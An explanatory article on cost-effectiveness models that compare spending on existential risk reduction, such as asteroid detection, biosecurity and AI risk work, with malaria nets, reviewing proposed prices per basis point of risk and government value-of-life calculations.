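# Cost-effectiveness models that compare existential risk reduction with other causes

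## What must be measured to compare malaria nets with a cut in extinction risk?

A cross-cause cost-effectiveness model compares how much good a donor could do by giving the same sum to very different kinds of charitable work, using a single scale. These include mosquito nets, vaccinations, campaigns to get hens out of cages, and efforts to reduce existential risk, which is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Funders are usually concerned with the risks from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Asteroids are a smaller danger but easier to measure, and some of the earliest estimates concern them.

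Many of the people who build these models belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the uses of money and time that do the most good. Such comparisons are rare even within the movement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that builds cross-cause models and runs a fund based on one, estimates that only 2% of the movement's prioritisation resources in 2025 went to comparing specific projects across causes. The rest went to choosing between broad causes or ranking projects within one. Rethink Priorities has an interest in showing that its own field is neglected, and the percentage depends on how a cause is defined, but Rethink Priorities is right that these comparisons are difficult. Anyone comparing nets with pandemic prevention needs a cost-effectiveness estimate for each, a rate of exchange between their benefits, and a way to act while unsure of the moral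 assumptions behind that rate, which is much more than a malaria specialist needs to choose between two countries.

### What it costs to save a life

The usual benchmark for conventional causes comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. It estimates that saving a life through malaria nets costs $5,500, averaged over grants from 2022 to 2024 (GiveWell 2021, last updated November 2025). Its estimates for its other top programmes range from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $4,500 for vaccination incentives.

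A net costs only about $6 to deliver. The cost per life is so much higher because most children who receive a net would have survived without it. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) sets out the steps for a grant of $1 million in Uganda:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost per net distributed | $4.25 |
| Share of nets in use | 63% |
| People sleeping under each net | 1.8 |
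| Share of the population under five | 17% |
| Cost per child under five sleeping under a net | $22.15 |
| Children under five reached by $1 million | about 45,000 |
| Years of effective protection | 2 |
| Yearly death rate from malaria and associated causes, without nets | 0.64% |
| Reduction in that death rate | 51% |

The grant therefore buys roughly 89,000 child-years of protection. Multiplying by 0.64% and then by 51% gives about 290 deaths averted, or $3,400 each. After several adjustments, including a 32% deduction for the chance that its money displaces other funders' spending on nets, GiveWell's final figure is about $5,000.

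Some of these inputs rest on firm evidence, such as the 51%, which comes from randomised trials. Others are less certain. GiveWell's middle range for the Ugandan death rate runs from 0.3% to 0.9%, a factor of three. In its general guidance, GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and uses them mainly to detect large differences. Estimates for new grants are still similar. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, from August 2026, estimates that the organisation's largest grant to date will avert about 67,000 deaths, or one per $4,100. The arithmetic below uses a round $5,000 per life.

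Health economists often prefer a finer unit, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. A year lost to early death counts as one DALY, and a year lived with an illness counts as a fraction that rises with severity. If a child dies at two but would otherwise have lived in good health to 62, the death counts as 60 DALYs. A programme that prevents such deaths for $5,000 each therefore averts a DALY for about $83. GiveWell (2017) does not rely on DALYs alone, because its programmes also raise incomes. It uses moral weights, which are the relative values assigned to different kinds of benefit. Averting the death of a child under five from malaria counts for 116 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. The estimate for bed nets therefore already depends on how averted deaths are weighed against income, since higher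 incomes in later life make up about a third of the modelled benefit in Uganda.

All these costs are averages, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do, which economists call marginal cost-effectiveness. GiveWell illustrates the difference with an imaginary net programme. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life saved, but donors who give after the first $1 million pay $8,000.

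### From dollars to a change in risk

Nobody can run a trial on extinction or count the extinctions that a grant prevented, so analysts use expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of ten lives. The Ugandan figure is also an expected value, since GiveWell cannot identify the 290 children. But the nets cover 45,000 children, so the actual result should be close to the expected one if the inputs are right. Extinction is a single event, so its outcome cannot average out in this way.

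The chain for risk work has fewer links than the chain for nets, and the links are much harder to measure. Money pays for something, such as a telescope survey or a research team. That work changes the probability of a catastrophe. The catastrophe, if it came, would destroy something of value. In symbols-free form:

**benefit per dollar = cut in the probability of catastrophe per dollar × value lost if the catastrophe happens**

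Reductions in extinction risk are usually measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a project lowers the probability of human extinction by one basis point, and only the roughly 8 billion people now alive are counted, the expected benefit is 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives saved. If malaria nets save a life for $5,000, saving that many lives with nets would cost $4 billion, so the basis point is worth up to $4 billion to a donor who could fund nets instead. The project would be ten times as cost-effective as nets if it cost $400 million, or $500 per expected life saved, and a tenth as cost-effective if it cost $40 billion.

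The $4 billion figure assumes that the alternative will stay as cheap as it is now, which is doubtful. GiveWell directed about $1.45 billion to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024, and another $4 billion would soon have to be spent in places where malaria is less severe. At $8,000 a life, the same one-basis-point cut in risk would be worth $6.4 billion. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill people who are alive today. Donors can use such calculations to set a fixed threshold, as the charity analysts at SoGive have tried to do. Counting future generations as well gives a far larger number.

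### Which risk, and how much of it

The basic equation needs the absolute cut in risk, but "a 1% cut in risk" can mean either a proportional or an absolute cut. If the risk is 10%, a proportional cut of 1% lowers it to 9.9%, a fall of 10 basis points, while an absolute cut of one percentage point lowers it to 9%, a fall of 100 basis points. If the risk is only 0.1%, the same proportional cut lowers it by a tenth of a basis point.

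The cost of saving a life-year by reducing existential risk depends heavily on how large the risk is to begin with. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) assume in each model that spending $250 billion would cut the existential risk from biological threats by 1% of its starting level. One model puts that starting level at between 0.05% and 2% over a century, so the absolute cut is between 0.0005 and 0.02 percentage points. Each life-year saved then costs $5 at the lowest starting risk and 12.5 cents at the highest. Another model has a much lower starting risk, and the cost reaches $1,600 at the top of its range.

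A price of $5 or less per life-year is far below $83 per DALY, but it depends on counting 10^16 life-years, nearly all of them in the future. Even in the most favourable case, the spending comes to $125 billion per basis point, about thirty times the $4 billion that a basis point is worth when only present lives count. A comparison with malaria nets therefore depends on the $250 billion spending figure, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat as a stand-in. They note that their main result, the advantage of existential risk reduction over ordinary biosecurity, does not depend on it.

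An estimate of extinction risk must also specify the period it covers. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 20%, and that if humanity survives the century, there is a 50% chance that something else ends it later. The probability of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Reducing this century's risk by one basis point raises that probability by only half a basis point, because the 50% chance of later extinction remains. This century's risk is the relevant one for people alive today, while the value of a long future depends on the risk over all time. Costs must cover the same period as the reduction in risk. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* suggests spending $250 million a year indefinitely on defence against asteroids and comets, which comes to $25 billion over a century before discounting. Comparing one year's budget with a century's fall in risk would understate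 the cost by a factor of 100.

Finally, as *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A plague that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people. Counted in present lives, it would be almost as bad as extinction, but the survivors might rebuild, and then most of the future would remain. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. It might kill comparatively few people and still destroy most of what humanity could have become. Multiplying its probability by 8 billion deaths would overstate the death toll and leave out the main loss. Funders often speak of global catastrophic risk (GCR), which covers any worldwide disaster, whether or not it would end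 humanity, so an estimate for "GCR work" may mix all of these cases.

### Asteroids as a test case

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) was an early attempt to carry out the whole calculation, estimating the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause human extinction. Matheny considered a hypothetical plan to find every near-Earth asteroid over the following century and deflect any on course to hit, and he assumed the defence would work half the time. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit on whose advisory board he sat, reports his result as about $2.50 per life-year saved.

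Matheny's price is that low because he valued extinction as the loss of all future human lives. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) also quotes his conclusion that even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. Those valuations set a different standard from GiveWell's. Governments value small cuts in many people's risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which in the United States is around $9 million per expected life saved. A donor who could fund nets instead pays $5,000 per life saved, so a project can easily pass the government's test and still be a poor use of that donor's money.

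Toby Newberry redid the estimate at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, using money that governments had actually spent. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, takes about $600 million as the cost of tracking asteroids to date and divides it by the probability of an impact, times the damage, times the chance that early detection averts the damage. He does this once for large impacts that fall short of extinction and once for the very largest:

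| | Catastrophe (1–10 km object) | Possible extinction (10 km or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of impact over a century | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Expected lives lost in an impact | 1.9 billion | 1 trillion |
| Chance that detection averts the loss | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Cost per expected life saved | $31,600 | $18,000 |

The trillion lives in the second column are 1% of a future of 100 trillion people, because Newberry gives an object of that size a 1% chance of causing extinction. He says the 1 in 20 is a placeholder. Replacing it with Matheny's one half would cut both costs tenfold and bring the first below the cost of saving a life with nets, but Matheny's plan included deflection, while Newberry's $600 million pays only for the search.

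The cut in extinction risk in the second column is 1 in 1.5 million, times 1 in 100, times 1 in 20, which makes 1 in 3 billion. That cut costs $600 million. At the same rate, a full basis point would cost $180 trillion, more than the world's yearly output, but the programme could not achieve a cut that large because the whole asteroid risk is far smaller than a basis point. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the programme would cost $225 million per expected life saved through lower extinction risk. Counting 100 trillion future people lowers that to the $18,000. If humanity spread through the Solar System, one dollar would save about 500 million lives on Newberry's figures.

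The case for further spending is weaker than the case for past spending. Astronomers have already tracked more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and the remaining chance of a catastrophic impact this century is about 1 in 120,000. Newberry supposes that another $1.2 billion could remove nearly all of that risk, at $75,000 per expected life. But he leaves out the 1 in 20 factor here, and so treats finding an asteroid as the same as stopping it. Restoring that factor raises the cost to about $1.5 million per expected life, nearly fifty times the programme's average to date.

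## How much should a donor pay to cut existential risk by one basis point?

To choose among projects that reduce existential risk, a funder needs to know the most it should pay for a one-basis-point cut. This limit is its willingness to pay per basis point, and grantmakers often call such a limit a bar. The cost per basis point is a separate estimate of what a cut costs through the available projects. A project passes if its cost per basis point is below the limit.

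In November 2021, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as Linch asked how much the movement should pay to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. An answer would settle some priorities before anyone estimated what a project would cost. Linch used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk this century, which are about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids (0.01 basis points) and 1 in 1,000 from climate change (10 basis points). At $100 million per basis point, removing all the asteroid risk would be worth only $1 million, and removing all the climate risk would be worth $1 billion.

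### The answers to the 2021 question

The forecaster NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviews several of the answers, and SoGive tabulates others. They differ by a factor of four million:

| Who answered | Method | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Stein-Perlman | Intuition, checked against the loss of existing funding | $25 million to $50 million |
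| William Kiely | An assumed advantage over global health | $34 million to $340 million |
| Simon Skade | Guesses at the risk if the movement lost money | $154 million |
| Linch | Intuition about past funding decisions | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Khorton | Present lives, at the cost of saving them through charity | $3.5 billion |
| NunoSempere | Present and future lives, in a steady population | $70 billion to $100 trillion |

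Linch was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million per basis point if the estimates behind them were solid, and at up to $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion, Linch leaned weakly against funding a project but favoured research and small starting grants, partly because more money might become available later. Linch opposed funding projects far above $10 billion per basis point. Linch reached these figures by working backwards from at least one unnamed project that people had come to see as worth funding without any important new evidence.

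Kiely also worked backwards from an estimate of cost-effectiveness, while saying that this was the wrong method. Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had said he expected the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. Kiely took $4,250 as the cost of saving a child's life through global health grants. If Todd was right, the Long-Term Future Fund saves 10 to 100 lives in expectation for the same amount, at $42.50 to $425 each. Cutting risk by a basis point saves 800,000 present lives in expectation, so it costs between $34 million and $340 million. The calculation only restates Todd's guess in other units. It also assumes that the whole advantage comes from saving people who would otherwise die in the catastrophe. If Todd was counting future generations too, a smaller cut in risk would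 produce the same advantage, and each basis point would cost more.

Skade assumed that the movement had $50 billion and guessed how likely an existential catastrophe would be over the next century if it lost some of that money. The guesses were 10% with all the money, 10.13% after losing $2 billion, and 17% after losing everything. By these guesses, the $2 billion reduces risk by 13 basis points, at $154 million per basis point. The average across the whole $50 billion is only $71 million per basis point, because a movement that lost money would give up its weakest projects first. A donor adding money should use the $154 million figure because it is the marginal cost.

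At first, $50 million of well-directed money, or about $100 million of typical spending on the long-term future, seemed to Stein-Perlman comfortably enough to buy a basis point. Stein-Perlman then asked whether it would be worth taking $100 million away from existing work on the long-term future to gain one basis point, and decided it would not. This halved the estimates to $25 million of well-directed money and $50 million of typical spending, apparently because the question was worded differently.

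Linch was somewhat reassured that other people had independently reached similar numbers. The agreement is weak evidence, since these people knew the same small pool of grants and none of them had measured a change in risk. In a note from September 2022, which SoGive reproduces, Linch called the figures off-the-cuff and worried that people would base large decisions on them.

Khorton's $3.5 billion comes from a different kind of reasoning. It uses the same malaria-net calculation as the $4 billion figure, but with a population of 7 billion instead of 8 billion.

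### Prices that count future people

In 2021 NunoSempere extended Khorton's calculation to later generations with a formula for a steady population:

**price per basis point = 0.0001 × N × X / d**

N is the number of people alive at any time, X is the sum the donor would pay for each of them, and d is a yearly discount rate. The discount can reflect less concern for later people or an unavoidable yearly risk of extinction. Each year counts for slightly less than the one before, so the entire future counts as 1/d years, which is 20 years at a 5% rate and 10,000 years at 0.01%.

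| People (N) | Value of each (X) | Discount rate (d) | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $5,000 | 5% | $70 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 3% | $333 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 0.01% | $100 trillion |

The last two rows differ only in the discount rate, which raises the price 300-fold, to about a year of the world's output. One critic in the thread objected to this sensitivity and called the assumption of a steady population unrealistic. NunoSempere replied that a steady population gives a lower bound on the value of the future, since humanity might grow.

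The formula also mixes units. It adds up years, so X should be the value of one year of one person's life, but $5,000 is roughly the cost of saving a whole life with malaria nets. The first row therefore counts the full cost of saving each person's life every year. Nets cost $83 per healthy year of life, and using that value for X reduces the first row to about $1.2 billion. This is less than Khorton's figure for present people alone, because at 5% the future counts as only 20 years.

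SoGive had a practical reason for wanting a number, since it needed a standard for deciding which charities to recommend. It started from the £5,000 per life that it already used for conventional charities and multiplied by the number of beings that extinction would destroy:

| Beings lost in extinction | 0.01% of them | Price per basis point at £5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^9 (people alive now) | 800,000 | £4 billion |
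| 5 × 10^55 (a vast future) | 5 × 10^51 | £2.5 × 10^55 |

The upper figure assumes both a large population and an extreme version of the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. In that case, cutting this century's risk by one basis point cuts the risk for all time by about one basis point. SoGive estimates that all the money in the world is between £10^13 and £10^14, so the upper figure is at least 10^41 times what anyone could pay.

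SoGive also modelled a middle case with 10^14 beings, a future of 800,000 years and no time of perils. At Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk per century, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting 8,000 centuries. Raising that chance to one basis point would require cutting the risk by 1,656 basis points, to about 11 basis points per century, and keeping it there. Saving 0.01% of 10^14 beings at £5,000 each is worth £50 trillion. Dividing that by 1,656 gives £30.19 billion for each basis point cut from the risk per century.

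This even division is misleading because nearly all the gain comes from the last few basis points. Cutting the risk per century from 16.67% to 16.66% leaves humanity's chance of lasting 8,000 centuries at practically zero, so the first basis point is worth almost nothing in this calculation. The calculation also requires the lower risk to hold in every century, but a grant made today might affect only this one.

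In the end SoGive set these results aside and tentatively proposed £750 million (about $1 billion) per basis point, the median of the forum answers. It reasoned that a threshold is useless if almost all charities pass it or almost all fail it. The proposed standard is therefore a summary of the guesses that Linch had warned people not to rely on. SoGive suggested that the forum figures were so much lower than its own range because the commenters had allowed for uncertainty. A better explanation, given in a comment on SoGive's post, is that most of the forum commenters were thinking about what a limited budget could buy.

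### What a basis point is worth and what to pay for it

NunoSempere later argued that people had been using "dollar value" in three different senses. The table sets them out, with the figures for a basis point when only the 8 billion people now alive count:

| Sense | How to calculate it | One basis point | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral value | $50,000 to $100,000 per year of life | $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion | How much good would the cut do? |
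| Comparison with health charities | $5,000 per life | $4 billion | Should the money go to risk work or global health? |
| Willingness to pay | The best projects the money can buy | Depends on the projects available | Which risk projects should get the money? |

The trillions in the first row assume that each person saved has 40 years left to live. Government valuations of life fall under this sense and also give very high figures.

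Suppose a fund has $1 billion to spend on reducing existential risk. One project would use all of it and cut the risk by half a basis point, saving 400,000 present lives in expectation. Spending the money on malaria nets at $5,000 a life would save 200,000, so the project does more good than nets. It costs $2 billion per basis point, well below the $4 billion limit. But suppose the fund could instead choose ten smaller projects that cost $100 million each and cut the risk by one basis point each, saving 8 million lives in expectation. A fund that approved the large project because it met the $4 billion limit would reduce the risk by nine and a half basis points less than it could have.

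The $4 billion figure is still a useful ceiling for a donor who counts only present lives. A donor who also counts future generations would have a higher ceiling, but still no reason to pay it while cheaper projects lack money.

NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health. He would have paid $6,000 if he had no alternative, but excellent headphones cost less than $500. He had made a similar point in 2021, when he noted that the prices from his formula would not matter in practice, because funders could probably buy the same cut in risk for much less.

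Global health grantmakers already separate the value of a benefit from the most they will pay for it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, values a DALY at $100,000. According to a statement quoted on the wiki page *Open Philanthropy*, in July 2022 the foundation required health grants to produce benefits worth 1,100 to 1,200 times the money spent, and it has since raised that standard to slightly over 2,000 times. The increase lowered the most it will pay to avert a DALY from about $90 to about $50, without changing the value it places on a DALY.

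Confusing a bar with an estimate of actual effect can also make risk work look absurdly good. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* takes the median of several proposed bars, equivalent to about $460 million per basis point, and treats it as the actual effect of a donation. On that assumption, each dollar cuts the risk of extinction by 2.17 × 10^-13. Multiplied by a future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives, this gives 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. The article uses the calculation to illustrate reasoning that it later questions. One problem is that a bar is what somebody would accept from a project, which is no evidence that any project achieves it.

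### The last dollar

If the right price depends on the other projects available, a funder that plans to spend for decades also has to consider future projects. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained its approach in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an 80,000 Hours interview from January 2021. A funder that picks its best opportunities first will do the least good with the last dollar it spends. Each dollar spent today leaves one less to spend at the end, so the funder should make every grant that does more good per dollar than that last dollar would, and save the rest of its money.

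For example, a foundation might expect the least cost-effective project it will ever fund to cost $500 million per basis point. It should accept a project at $300 million per basis point today and turn down one at $800 million, even if it has the money. Investment returns lower the limit. If the foundation's savings would double before it funded that least cost-effective project, each dollar spent today would leave it two dollars less to spend then, so the limit today would be $250 million.

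Nobody knows what the last grant will be, so Cotra looked for a fallback, a project that could absorb nearly any amount of money at a predictable return. In global health, that fallback is GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. So many people live at about the same level of poverty that even a very large foundation would not run out of recipients. Cotra wanted an equivalent for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. She called it the "GiveDirectly of longtermism".

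She chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Developing a vaccine or antiviral took several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending on broad-spectrum vaccines, rapid detection and stockpiles might cut this to a month or a few weeks. Her estimate assumed that humanity would eventually acquire this ability without the money, which would only bring it forward. If it arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit would be some fraction of one year's existential risk from disease. As a made-up example, if that risk were 3 basis points a year and the new ability removed a third of it, having it a year earlier would cut total risk by one basis point.

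Cotra's result was roughly $200 trillion per world saved in expectation, or $20 billion per basis point (one ten-thousandth). She thought this a good return "in some sort of cosmic sense", since $200 trillion is less than two years of the world's output. It is a poor return for a donor who counts only people alive today. One ten-thousandth of them is 800,000 people, so the cost is $25,000 per life, about five times the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

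Linch found Cotra's $20 billion figure hard to reconcile with the much lower prices that funders seemed to be paying. But Cotra was estimating the minimum good the last dollar could do, which makes $20 billion a maximum price. She called the estimate conservative and said that Open Philanthropy thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. She wanted to check whether funders concerned with the long-term future could spend a very large budget without running out of worthwhile projects. At the time, Open Philanthropy could not find enough grants to fund, so the estimate did not change its immediate spending. NunoSempere cautions against using $20 billion as a bar for choosing among risk projects. A donor might reasonably prefer paying that price to funding global health work and still expect to find much cheaper ways of reducing existential risk.

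### Setting a bar from the budget

NunoSempere proposes deriving the price from the money available. He estimates that donors could devote $3 billion to $15 billion to existential risk, and that the risk itself is 7% to 30% over roughly a century. If those donors could eliminate the risk by spending everything they had, he argues, that would be a good outcome. Spending $9 billion to remove a risk of 18%, or 1,800 basis points, would mean paying $5 million per basis point. His simulation gives an average of $5.4 million, and he recommends enthusiastically funding any project below that price. The method does not show that such projects exist. It also ties the price to donors' wealth, so doubling their funds would double it.

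For an upper limit, NunoSempere imagines the largest effort that humanity might manage against a threat such as misaligned AI or a pandemic. Between 10 million and 100 million people would work on it for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and would reduce the risk from 100% to zero. With 30 million people paid $60,000 a year for 16 years, the effort would cost about $29 trillion, or $2.9 billion for each of 10,000 basis points. His own median is about $3 billion. He concedes that this limit does not logically apply to a small group of donors who care more about the future. He still treats a higher price as a warning, because a method that expensive could not solve the problem even if the whole world paid for it.

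He places a benchmark for technical AI safety research between these limits, with a median cost of $26.7 million per basis point. The mean cost in the same simulation is $93.8 billion, because the research achieves almost nothing in some runs, which makes its cost per basis point enormous. A donor who wants the largest expected cut in risk should average the basis points bought per dollar rather than the cost per basis point. That average is about 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point.

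Open Philanthropy also tried to estimate value per dollar, but set its bar differently. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes what it did after the funders associated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and the price of Meta shares fell. Holden Karnofsky and his team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some by the FTX-associated funders, and divided the list into tiers. They then considered how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a real return of 5%, a fund can spend about 8% of its starting capital a year and last 20 years, or 5.5% a year and last 50.

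They settled on funding everything in the top four tiers, and grants in the fifth under certain conditions, such as a quick investigation. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending over those 18 months would have met a bar set at the fourth tier, and 70% a bar set at the fifth. The ranking did not require anyone to state by how many basis points a grant would reduce risk. Karnofsky agreed that the ideal method was to compare each grant with the worst one the foundation would ever make. But he had seen several attempts at the estimates this required, and none had produced recommendations that he trusted over informal judgement.

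A bar set in this way changes with the funder's circumstances. Open Philanthropy adjusted its cost-effectiveness bar in 2022 after a stock market decline reduced its assets, so a project could fall short of the new bar without becoming less effective. The bar also doesn't describe a typical grant. In a 2022 update on its work to build the longtermist movement, Open Philanthropy judged the best tenth of its funding to be at least ten times as effective per dollar as the worst tenth. If the worst tenth cost $500 million per basis point, the best would cost $50 million or less.

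Staff time complicates any price in dollars. According to the same update, the time of skilled people working on important projects was scarcer than money. Linch made a similar point about small grants. A project that cut risk by a thousandth of a basis point for $100,000 would match the rate of $100 million per basis point, but finding and evaluating it could use up much of the benefit.

GiveWell publishes the bar for its grants, which it set at eight times its benchmark in November 2025 and has since reported lowering (GiveWell, 2026). Neither Coefficient Giving nor Longview Philanthropy, which directed more than $50 million in 2025, appears to have published a price per basis point. Karnofsky said he could give little public detail because the bar was defined by comparison with particular grants. A commenter on his post who was familiar with the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship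 said this secrecy made the incubator more hesitant to start projects in areas such as biosecurity, because its researchers could not tell what standard they had to meet. Another commenter replied that people would read the tiers as verdicts on whole organisations without seeing most of the information behind them.

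## How much is risk reduction worth if only people alive today count?

A government that counted only its own living citizens could still justify spending very large sums on existential risk, because the value of a statistical life (VSL) is high. Economists estimate the VSL from what people will pay for their own safety. Some studies ask people directly, while others look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or at how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on the wage studies. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life in expectation, so the VSL is $10 million.

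The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and incomes rose. Cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 33,000 of about 330 million Americans in expectation. At $14.2 million per life, that cut is worth about $470 billion to the US government, before any discount for delay. A donor who counts everyone alive, but could fund malaria nets instead, should pay at most $4 billion for it.

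### Jones on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the VSL to AI. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is larger than 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to give up.

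Jones next uses a VSL of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The payment would protect the rest of people's lives, perhaps 40 years or more, so they could spread it over time. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate. These figures are for removing the whole risk, and actual spending might remove only a little of it. The calculation also applies the VSL to a much larger risk than those it is based on, which are around 1 in 10,000. People who have already given up much of their income will be less willing to give up the rest.

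Jones's full model allows for both problems. People divide their income between consumption and risk reduction for ten years, and at the end of that period humanity either survives or goes extinct. The best share of income to spend on risk reduction, s, satisfies this condition:

**s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of an average American's consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

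That is only a rough lower bound, because effectiveness itself changes as spending rises. In his baseline case, Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Another year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changes one assumption at a time:

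| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

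Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random (a Monte Carlo simulation), including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

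These shares seem too high on Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to mismatch units. It measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to spending. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

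A risk ten times as large would offset the correction exactly, so 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. Those two risks are the medians from the survey of AI researchers, and anyone who accepts them can keep Jones's conclusion. A 1% risk supports it only if spending reduces risk more effectively than he assumes. He assumes that spending is not very effective. In his baseline, the first $310 billion would cut the risk by about a third of a basis point, at roughly $900 billion per basis point.

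### A package of precautions

Shulman and Thornley expect money to achieve far more. In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), they ask whether the US government should fund a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not it causes extinction.

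They estimate the risk by combining Toby Ord's figures for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

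The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then choose cautious values for everything else:

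| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value going to Americans alive today (80%) | $517 billion |

The package passes a cost-benefit test even if only living Americans count. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the costs. If they also use a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

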